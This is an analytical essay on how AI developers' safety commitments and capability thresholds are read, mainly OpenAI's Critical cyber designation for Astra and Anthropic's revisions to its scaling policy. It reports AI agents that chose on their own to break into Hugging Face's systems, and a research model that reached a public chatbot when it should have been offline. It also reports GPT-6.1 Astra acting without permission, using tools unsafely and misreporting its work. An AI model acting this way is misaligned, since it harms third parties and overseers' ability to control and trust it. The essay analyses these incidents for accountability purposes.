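In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, the first time it had activated those stronger safeguards. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, as it had done for earlier models, but it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed it. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The new restrictions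 on use covered a narrow range of weapons topics, so they would have affected most customers very little even if they proved unnecessary.

Nine months later, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic faced similar doubt about another threshold, AI R&D-4, but this time determined that its model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross it. The threshold concerned a model's ability to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

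Anthropic did not want to rely on those assessments alone, so it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5. The report covered much the same danger as an affirmative case would have. A critic could still ask why doubt was enough for Anthropic to treat one threshold as crossed for Opus 4 but not another for Opus 4.6. Anthropic would presumably answer that ruling out the capability had become difficult but was still possible. Outsiders would find such a fine distinction hard to check, since Anthropic itself describes the evidence as subjective. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

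A finding like the one on Opus 4.6 also depends on how often the tests detect the capability, which was 95 per cent in the worked example. A developer can estimate that rate only from models it already understands, and a model that makes a sudden jump in ability would be unlike those. A series of correct negative findings therefore gives little assurance about such a model.

### Confession, caution or advertising

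A precautionary designation reveals little about the model, so outsiders tend to read it as information about the company, and some treat it as a confession. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex despite "triggering" the High threshold, in Fortune's (2026) wording. OpenAI had applied the designation because it could not rule High out. The accusation still had a reasonable basis, because if a designation brings duties into force, it does so whether the developer knows the model has crossed the threshold or just can't rule it out.

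Others saw caution, especially in August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber concerns. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* described the company as slowing down "for once". A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release.

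By 3 September the same label was part of a product launch. OpenAI opened its *Safety overview* (2026) by calling Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and in the next sentence called it the first to reach Critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explained the threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That ability would worry a regulator but appeal to a company shopping for security software.

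What the developer gave up is some help in choosing between these interpretations. In August, OpenAI was delaying a product and pausing research, which makes publicity a less likely motive. The September announcement is harder to classify, because by then the designation no longer prevented a sale. However, OpenAI did withhold the most advanced cyber functions from most customers, which a company interested only in publicity would have had less reason to do.

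### The duty to halt

For every Critical threshold, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Readers can disagree about when the halt begins, what it covers and when it ends.

OpenAI uses different triggers for different duties. The instruction to halt applies to a model that "can" do what the Critical threshold describes. OpenAI also requires additional safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" Critical, and promises to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. Together, these passages suggest a graduated response, with extra safeguards for a model that may be Critical and a halt once it is. The worked example shows why that could be sensible. However, OpenAI did not present this as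 a scheme, and it gave no rule for a model that it can neither forecast to reach Critical nor rule out as Critical.

"Further development" could mean more training of the same model, training of its successors, or any research that uses it. It is also unclear when the halt ends. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Fortune in July that the framework prescribes safeguards that "need to be implemented before development can continue". The instruction itself only requires OpenAI to specify them, which a company can do quickly. Calvin's interpretation is still a fair reading of the whole framework, because OpenAI separately requires that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during the development of a Critical model. On that view, specifying the standard ends the halt, but work cannot properly resume until the safeguards exist.

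OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. That update would have been the natural time to answer these questions, but OpenAI instead applied the 2025 definition to Astra.

### Whether an internal model had already crossed the line

The first public argument over the duty to halt came before the Astra announcement. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on 25 July that several experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face attack had met the Critical definition. If so, OpenAI should have halted the models' development.

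A model meets that definition if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and develop, without human help, working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Calvin said that it "looks awfully like" the internal model met the criteria and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading would put the models past the threshold, since they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that the flaws might not have covered "all severity levels", and that the definition might require attacks on the deepest layers of an operating system, which these models had not necessarily shown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy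 at the AI Policy Network, argued that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works.

Without claiming to know that the model was Critical, Wildeford argued that an attack on another company was enough evidence to put the burden on OpenAI to prove that it wasn't. His position is strong because OpenAI had the model and the records, which the public lacked.

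OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. When it disclosed the incident, it had said it would take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group under the framework after its own review. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the incident mainly to a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company had never intended to release. OpenAI had quarantined the model's weights. It did not state whether the model had reached Critical.

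The second half of the definition provides a stronger case that the threshold had been crossed. Nobody gave the agents a plan for attacking Hugging Face or even told them to attack it. They had puzzles to solve and chose the target themselves, which is more independence than the definition requires. OpenAI wrote that the agents used previously unknown flaws and gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's systems. Whether this meets the definition depends largely on whether those systems were "hardened", a word OpenAI doesn't define, and whether the approach was "novel".

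OpenAI could object that the threshold concerns what one model can do, whereas here many agents pooled their work. But that would be hard to reconcile with its later tests of Astra, which it allowed to use up to 64 subagents at a time. OpenAI also couldn't object that the models ran with reduced safeguards, because the threshold measures ability before safeguards. A stronger objection is that one episode against a few organisations doesn't establish an ability to break into many critical systems, which the first half of the definition requires. The public evidence supports saying that the model may have been Critical, but doesn't show that it was.

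OpenAI's later descriptions differ slightly. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was "designating" at Critical, which leaves open whether an earlier model had qualified without being designated. Two days later, in the system card, it called Astra its first model "to reach" the level. That implies OpenAI had found that the research model did not reach Critical, but it gave no reasons for such a finding.

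After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the model and paused certain frontier training for two weeks, which was some of what a halt would have involved. The missing designation still mattered, because without it OpenAI had no clear obligation to specify a Critical standard before starting again, and critics had no official finding to dispute.

### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

OpenAI said Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. It also said that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It announced this the next day.

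Much of the evidence that turned this doubt into a positive finding came from long trials on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra developed a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

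Automated tests supported the finding but could not have established it. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. So OpenAI built a second version from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular, the outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

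A sceptic could therefore argue that Astra had not met the threshold as written, because the definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems and OpenAI's experts described success against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI evidently judged the evidence as a whole, as its framework allows, and chose the finding that imposed heavier duties. That choice counts in its favour, though by then it had already prepared the safeguards it needed for release.

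### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI described its pauses in several announcements, most fully in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). The type of training that announcement mentions most is reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | What it stopped or held back | What continued or resumed |
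|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | No public finding | Certain frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks | Smaller-scale work afterwards, under stricter controls |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Astra work that met them |
| 18 August | May be Critical | The largest planned training run, and many tasks awaiting a move to more secure systems | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
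| 28 August | May be Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | The large training run |
| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release |
| 3 September | Critical, with safeguards judged sufficient | The most advanced cyber functions, for most users | Release |

On a strict reading, OpenAI did not "halt further development", because some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August. OpenAI also restarted its large training run, which was for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The company's biggest project was therefore running again when the duty to halt most clearly applied. OpenAI itself wrote on 18 August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which accurately describes something less than a halt.

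On a lenient reading, OpenAI complied fully and perhaps did more than it had to. The duty begins when OpenAI finds that a model is Critical, which it did on 1 September, and ends when OpenAI has specified the standards. If the controls it had introduced since July were those standards, the duty ended as soon as it began. The August pauses were then voluntary, or the extra protection that the framework requires for models that may be heading for Critical. The order of events also looks sensible on this reading, because OpenAI wrote the requirements first and restarted the run once they were in place.

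The lenient reading fits the condition in the clause, since a halt "until" standards exist is presumably meant to make sure they exist. Its drawback is that OpenAI decides when to announce a finding. A developer could keep a model at "cannot rule out" while it finished its standards, then designate the model without ever halting. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed the finding for this reason, and three and a half weeks is not long for this kind of testing. But to check, an outsider would need to know when the Safety Advisory Group had seen enough evidence, and OpenAI hasn't published that date.

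On a reading based on the clause's purpose, the test is whether anyone worked on a possibly Critical model under controls designed for a weaker one. OpenAI's record after 7 August is fairly good by that test. It paused the Astra work that fell short of the new controls, moved safety research to the secure systems first, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. This reading is more demanding than the lenient one, because it applies even while it is uncertain whether the model is Critical, and less demanding than the strict one, because it lets protected work continue. It is probably the most useful way to judge what OpenAI did, but it requires a somewhat generous interpretation of the word "halt".

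### Whether OpenAI published a Critical standard

Both the lenient reading and the one based on purpose depend on OpenAI having specified a Critical standard. The 2025 framework's appendix of illustrative safeguards and security practices covers only the High level.

OpenAI does not appear to have published an equivalent for Critical, but on 1 September it described the safeguards required for a model like Astra. They must prevent malicious users from developing attacks on hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model. The system card details the measures, which include encrypting stored copies of the model, monitoring its reasoning, and requiring it to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

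These descriptions show what OpenAI did for Astra, but a standard would also show what would have been insufficient. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but without a published minimum, outsiders cannot tell whether 85 per cent would have delayed the release.

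OpenAI may have specified such minimums internally. The clause doesn't require publication, and the card summarises a longer Safeguards Report that OpenAI withheld partly because it could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep some details secret, but a weaker one for withholding the general form of the standard, since OpenAI published a standard for High.

One of the new requirements did include a number that outsiders could compare with events. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that when its monitors raised a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September, a research model that should have been offline got access to a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the run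 stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI missed its target by about two hours if this was a highest-priority alert, but the target didn't apply if the alert had a lower priority. Outsiders could read the episode either way, though OpenAI could settle the question by disclosing the alert's priority.

OpenAI then stopped training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added precautions. This was closer to the ordinary meaning of "halt further development" than anything it had announced in August. The pause came after a security failure, without any new capability finding.

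### The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned to launch in October. The problem was how the new model behaved, whereas the threshold dispute over the original Astra had been about what the model could do. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work.

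Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* summarised Wall Street Journal reporting that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable when explaining what it had done. But it had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, the tendency to stop before finishing a difficult task. Jain described this as a trade-off, since a model that pushes through obstacles is more likely to push past its limits.

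OpenAI does not appear to have published the bar. The nearest thing in its framework is the appendix on misaligned models, under which OpenAI could argue that a model is safe because it consistently follows instructions or shows "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception. The appendix suggests ways to test this but gives no passing score. OpenAI also gave no passing score for the alignment evaluation it announced with Astra, though it did publish some of Astra's results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for example, monitors raised about half as many serious flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider who concluded that a successor must do at least as well as the model it replaces would be guessing.

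A more favourable reading connects the decision to the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that models with Critical cyber ability need "a very high standard for alignment". If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable as its predecessor, OpenAI may have been applying that requirement when it withheld the model. Jain mentioned an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment in a statement to CBS News but did not tie it to the framework or any threshold.

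OpenAI delayed Astra by a few weeks because it reached a published threshold, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether because it missed an unpublished bar. Few safety advocates would object to withholding the model. But if OpenAI had decided that the improvement in laziness outweighed the loss of control and released it, advocates would have had no published score to show that the model had failed.

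## Whose reading of a commitment counts

Outsiders can hold a developer to a published commitment only if they can establish what it requires. When readings differ, the one that counts could be what the developer meant, the plain meaning of the words, what a reasonable reader would take them to mean, or what the developer knew readers were relying on.

### What the author meant and what the words say

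The case for going by the author's meaning is that a promise is voluntary, so a company that offers one thing should not owe another because someone misunderstood it. The author also knows what each clause was for, which helps in situations nobody foresaw. OpenAI used this defence when it explained which models its requirement for misalignment safeguards was meant to cover.

William Paley, an English clergyman and philosopher, gave a counterexample to the view that a promise means whatever its author meant by it. In *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), he describes how Temures, better known as the conqueror Timur or Tamerlane, promised the garrison of Sebastia that he would shed no blood if they surrendered. They surrendered, and he buried them alive. On this view, Temures kept his promise, because he had intended this from the start. Safety frameworks also raise a more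 ordinary problem, because many people draft, approve and explain a framework, and they may not all have meant the same thing.

Readers who go by a commitment's plain words don't have to find out what an executive was thinking, and everyone can check the same text. But by that standard, Temures kept his promise to shed no blood when he buried people alive. The words are also little help when they support two readings, or when two clauses of the same document conflict.

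### What a reasonable reader would understand

Courts generally interpret a contract by asking what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood. If two reasonable meanings remain, they tend to prefer the one that is worse for the drafter. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) includes this rule, which lawyers call *contra proferentem*. The reasoning is that the drafter could have been clearer and should not gain from having been vague. Courts usually apply the rule only when other evidence has not settled the meaning.

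The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, is stricter with sellers. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), if a claim conveys more than one meaning to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. It doesn't matter whether the seller intended that meaning or whether most consumers would take it. Accurate small print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. But sellers aren't liable for unreasonable readings, such as a few customers' belief that Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

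The main difficulty is deciding who the reasonable reader is. Safety researchers will study a framework's changelog and customers won't, so the two groups may reasonably read the same commitment differently. The FTC can deal with this by forbidding a claim that misleads either group. That works less well for a promise about future conduct, because the developer eventually has to act and may not be able to satisfy both groups. It may also owe something it neither intended to promise nor knew anyone expected.

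### What the author knew readers were relying on

Paley held that a promise binds in the sense in which the promiser believed the other party accepted it. Temures knew that the garrison expected to live, so he owed them their lives. Paley did not want the listener's understanding alone to settle the matter, because people could then be committed to things they never intended. He also thought that anyone who knowingly and voluntarily raises an expectation has as strict a duty to meet it as if they had promised. For example, someone who brings up a relative's child as the heir to a large fortune owes the child a fortune. By this standard, what a company's leaders and staff tell people can matter as much as what the company publishes.

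The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains promises through the assurance they give. In his account, a speaker who deliberately leads a listener to expect something must do it unless the listener agrees otherwise or there is some special justification for not doing it. This applies when the speaker knows that the listener wants to be sure of it and both understand that the speaker means to give that assurance.

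Scanlon also describes weaker duties, which apply even if the speaker gave no such assurance. Speakers must take care not to create false expectations that could cause others significant loss. If they have created one, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning may be enough, but not after a promise, because the listener was entitled to what was promised.

The strongest objection to a rule based on a company's knowledge is that outsiders can rarely prove what the company knew. Such a rule may even reward a developer for not finding out how people read its policy, although Scanlon's duty of care partly deals with this. A public commitment also has thousands of readers, who have no obvious way to agree to release the company from it.

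### Which of these rules bind an AI developer

Paley and Scanlon offer moral arguments, which no court will enforce as such. The rule against the drafter has legal force where there is a contract, such as one with a customer or an investor. A policy on a company's website is not usually a contract with everyone who reads it, but American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract when someone predictably relied on it and injustice would otherwise follow. An employee who took a job because of a safety policy could try that argument, but would have to show that the policy made a definite promise despite any clause that let the company revise it.

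Federal law against deceptive commercial practices binds AI companies that sell to Americans, and the 1983 statement explains how the FTC applies it. The law covers a safety claim if the claim is likely to affect what customers buy or how they use the product. This effect is easier to show for a slogan in an advertisement than for a clause deep in a framework. The claim must also have been misleading when the company made it, and a later change of mind by the company doesn't prove that it was.

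In most disputes about a voluntary framework, then, all four approaches are ways of arguing about what the developer is obliged to do, and the usual penalty is a loss of trust.

### What Anthropic wrote about pausing

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed in bold type to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level. It separately committed to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the measures for containing it, although the "and/or", read alone, might seem to let Anthropic hold back a release while training continued. It also committed to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

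In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy in similar terms, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that policy on 24 February 2026.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Whenever it cannot meet the safety requirements for a model's level | For highly capable models, if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures and it does not yet match them |
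| Safeguards for future, more dangerous models | Requirements for Anthropic, which it would define one level at a time | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally, alongside more modest plans of its own |
| What allows work to go ahead | The required safety measures are in place | Anthropic's leaders approve a Risk Report explaining why the benefits justify the risks |
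| Plans for improving safety | Commitments | A published roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic gave up its general commitment to stop if it could not make a more dangerous model safe, but it kept its existing safeguards. It wrote that it would maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies did.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

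Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it had not made sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. Its tests could show that a model was near a threshold but often not whether the model had crossed it, so the results were weak grounds for asking governments and other companies to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet,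 but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version and had pushed for the change for about a year, gave the fullest defence. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards, to try out ideas for regulation, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a core aim. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed thieves by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or putting so much into security that the effect would be similar.

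Karnofsky thought a pause by Anthropic alone would probably do more harm than good. Nine months after applying its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that if a company stopped work on evidence like that, most people would think it was raising a false alarm.

These are serious arguments for changing the policy, but they don't settle what Anthropic owed people under the old one. Some of Anthropic's sharpest critics agree with the change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking a promise (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

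### Whether the policy always allowed revision

Anthropic mainly responds to the charge that it broke a promise by saying it had always reserved the right to change the policy, which is true. In the 2023 text, Anthropic described its commitments as part of a framework that would "evolve over time". The board had to approve updates after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help hold the company to its mission, and Anthropic had to publish each change before acting on it.

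If Anthropic could use this procedure to change anything, its commitment to pause meant "we will pause in these conditions unless we first publish a different policy". Such a commitment still has some value, because the company has to announce that it is lowering its standards and face the criticism. But it gives readers no assurance about what the company will do once a pause becomes expensive.

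The 2023 wording suggests a narrower power. Anthropic expected "most updates" to be incremental, such as adding a level or slightly modifying the tests, but it could envisage a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would loosen the rules only in consultation with governments and would present its case publicly as far as possible. It would have had little reason to describe such a demanding exception if the board could loosen the policy just as much in ordinary times.

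A reader of the whole passage would expect a major retreat to be rare and to need an extraordinary reason, although a defender could fairly point out that "most" leaves room for larger changes and that an example of an emergency doesn't rule out other reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused while careless ones continued, "has not yet arisen".

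Karnofsky went further and wrote that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. That warning is hard to find in the 2023 text. Its emergency exception is much narrower, and in a footnote Anthropic specifically refused to use the danger of other companies' models as an excuse for its own. Version 2 came closer to what Karnofsky described, since it allowed weaker safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. Mowshowitz points out that the rival still had to be at the threshold or about to pass it, whereas under version 3 Anthropic can reach it first.

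If the policy were a contract, the rule against the drafter would favour the reading that gives Anthropic less power to revise it, because both readings are reasonable and Anthropic wrote the words. The FTC's point about headlines would also count against Anthropic, which put the pause in bold on the second page and the details of revision on the tenth. But the policy was not an advertisement, and its introduction told readers to expect changes.

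### Who relied on the pause

Accounts differ on how binding Anthropic meant its 2023 policy to be. Karnofsky always thought of it as a first version, and would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had known that people would see loosening it as dishonourable. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka wrote that other employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind Anthropic even if it later wanted to change course. In almost every such conversation, he wrote, they had said he should hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been clear and consistent.

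Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, became the main example. He had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and quoted the bold sentence. Habryka later cited this as proof that staff had presented the policy as binding. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining what the conditions were, and had never claimed that Anthropic would not change them. That accurately describes what he wrote. But someone who asks when a company will pause probably wants to know what it will do, and its power to change the conditions is an important part of the answer.

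Another commenter, aysja, said the change broke a "meaningful promise" that many people had relied on, including in career decisions. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and who had acted on it. It is reasonable to ask for those specifics. Habryka's account describes the conversations in detail but does not name the employees, and a general feeling of betrayal doesn't show that anyone took a job or dropped a campaign because of the policy.

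Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's own employees. Drake Thomas, who supports version 3, wrote that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. In the exchange Mowshowitz reproduced, Thomas called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. He also agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. Karnofsky acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

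These admissions meet much of Paley's test. They show that Anthropic gave people the impression, and that staff who talked to those people had good reason to know it. They don't show what the board or the chief executive believed in 2023.

The timing is also awkward for Anthropic. According to Thomas, staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3 by January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published version 2.2, which referred to "a public commitment not to train or deploy". Anthropic had not necessarily decided on the change by then, and Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved version 3 only "very recently". But by the spring of 2025, people at Anthropic had reason to think the commitment might not last, and readers of version 2.2 had no warning of that.

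Scanlon's distinction between promises and other expectations helps in judging Anthropic's change to the policy, which it made and explained before reaching the higher levels. If Anthropic had only raised an expectation, that warning may have been enough for people who could still change their plans, though it came too late for anyone who had joined the company in 2023 because of the pause. If Anthropic had given an assurance, it needed a special justification beyond the warning. It tried to give one by arguing that pausing alone would make the world less safe. The evidence favours treating the 2023 policy as an assurance, though a weaker one than critics describe, because the policy itself said that it would change.

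Karnofsky objects that this attitude makes companies afraid to correct mistakes. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that change is bad. But he credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks. He had expected such policies to work because falling short would be embarrassing, and that pressure is hard to maintain if a company can lower the standard without embarrassment. Mowshowitz saw people's anger at broken commitments as the enforcement mechanism.

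### The undertaking to define the next safety level

An earlier, smaller dispute in May 2025 also concerned a company's power to revise its commitments. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and argued that it had not done so.

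The original text supports the complaint and is stricter than Obsolete's summary. Obsolete described a promise about releasing an ASL-3 model, but Anthropic had committed to define the ASL-4 tests earlier, before it continued training past the point where the ASL-3 tests gave a warning. By May 2025 Anthropic had published capability thresholds that called for more than ASL-3, and its spokesperson relied on these in a reply. But as Obsolete noted, the 2023 promise also covered the tests that would warn of ASL-4, which the current policy did not include.

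But Anthropic had already withdrawn the commitment. In the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into neat levels. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its release of Opus 4 less than two months later therefore followed the policy then in force.

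The word "quietly" is about half right. Anthropic disclosed the change in the policy document, and Obsolete updated its article to mention that a marked-up copy linked from the website discussed it. But in its website summary, Anthropic announced the new commitment to reconsider thresholds without mentioning the one it replaced. Someone who read only the summary would have thought Anthropic had added a promise, when it had replaced a specific one with a more general one. The FTC's warning about accurate small print fits this situation well, even if the FTC's rules don't apply.

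The spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, since the board had to approve each change. That procedure guards against a hasty decision by one executive, but it doesn't protect people who relied on the old text, because they have no say in it.

### The promise not to advance the frontier

The critics in the third dispute have much less text to rely on. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. Several people in the AI safety community objected that Anthropic had promised not to push forward the frontier, meaning the most advanced abilities available anywhere.

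Anthropic's main public statement on the subject was *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023. It explained that Anthropic generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said that Anthropic had held back the first Claude in 2022 and began to offer it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A reader could easily infer that Anthropic would keep behaving this way, but the statement describes only an attitude and a past decision, and makes no promise about later releases. Anthropic's September 2023 policy makes no such promise either. It made building more capable models conditional on safety measures, but did not require Anthropic to stay behind its rivals.

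The claim that Anthropic made a promise therefore depends on private conversations. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, recalled that in 2022 employees had told him "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier" to justify working there. Mowshowitz had the same impression and wrote that Anthropic should have known how many people shared it, yet nobody seemed to have corrected them. Habryka believed there had been a promise but accepted that the evidence was largely private and looked ambiguous from outside.

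Anthropic did not break its word in the literal sense, because it had not published a promise. Paley thought that knowingly raising an expectation was enough to create an obligation, but an employee's account of the company's plans is weak evidence of what its leaders knew or authorised. The better criticism is that Anthropic took too little care. People were choosing jobs and deciding whether to support the company partly on this understanding, and a short public statement could have corrected it. Thomas thought that talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered considerably more for recruitment than the scaling policy.

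### A pause without a promise

Some critics expected that Anthropic would never pause without the commitment to do so. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when its policy did not require it. By July, Anthropic had written in version 3.4 that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases to make its models safer.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the decision as proactive and not a response to any incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

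Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Six weeks may not be long enough, and the cost is hard to judge, since Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. Still, the pause is evidence that a developer may pause when nothing obliges it to. In February, outsiders lost a published condition that they could have used to know when to expect a pause and to object if none came.

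In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". Even if read as a promise, this gives little assurance, because it depends on what Anthropic believes, and outsiders have no way of telling when that belief has changed.

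## Methods for choosing a threshold when readings may differ

A developer has to set a threshold before it knows which reading will prevail. Researchers, companies and the EU have proposed several procedures for setting one. Most deal with uncertainty about what a model can do and how much harm could follow, and each relies at some point on words that people can read differently.

### Working back from an acceptable risk

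Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. The developer first states how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model that traces the steps from someone's use of the AI to the harm and estimates how likely each step is. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the developer's limit.

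Suppose a developer will accept its model causing one extra catastrophic attack per 1,000 years, and expects people with basic training to make ten serious attempts a year. That is 10,000 attempts in 1,000 years, so the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 1 in 10,000. If safeguards stop 99 of every 100 people who seek the model's help, the developer can accept a model that is 100 times as helpful.

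This method justifies where the threshold is set and makes some disagreements easier to identify. A critic who expects 100 attempts a year will want a limit of 1 in 100,000 per attempt. The critic and the developer can then see that they disagree about the number of attempts, whereas they might otherwise have argued about the word "significantly".

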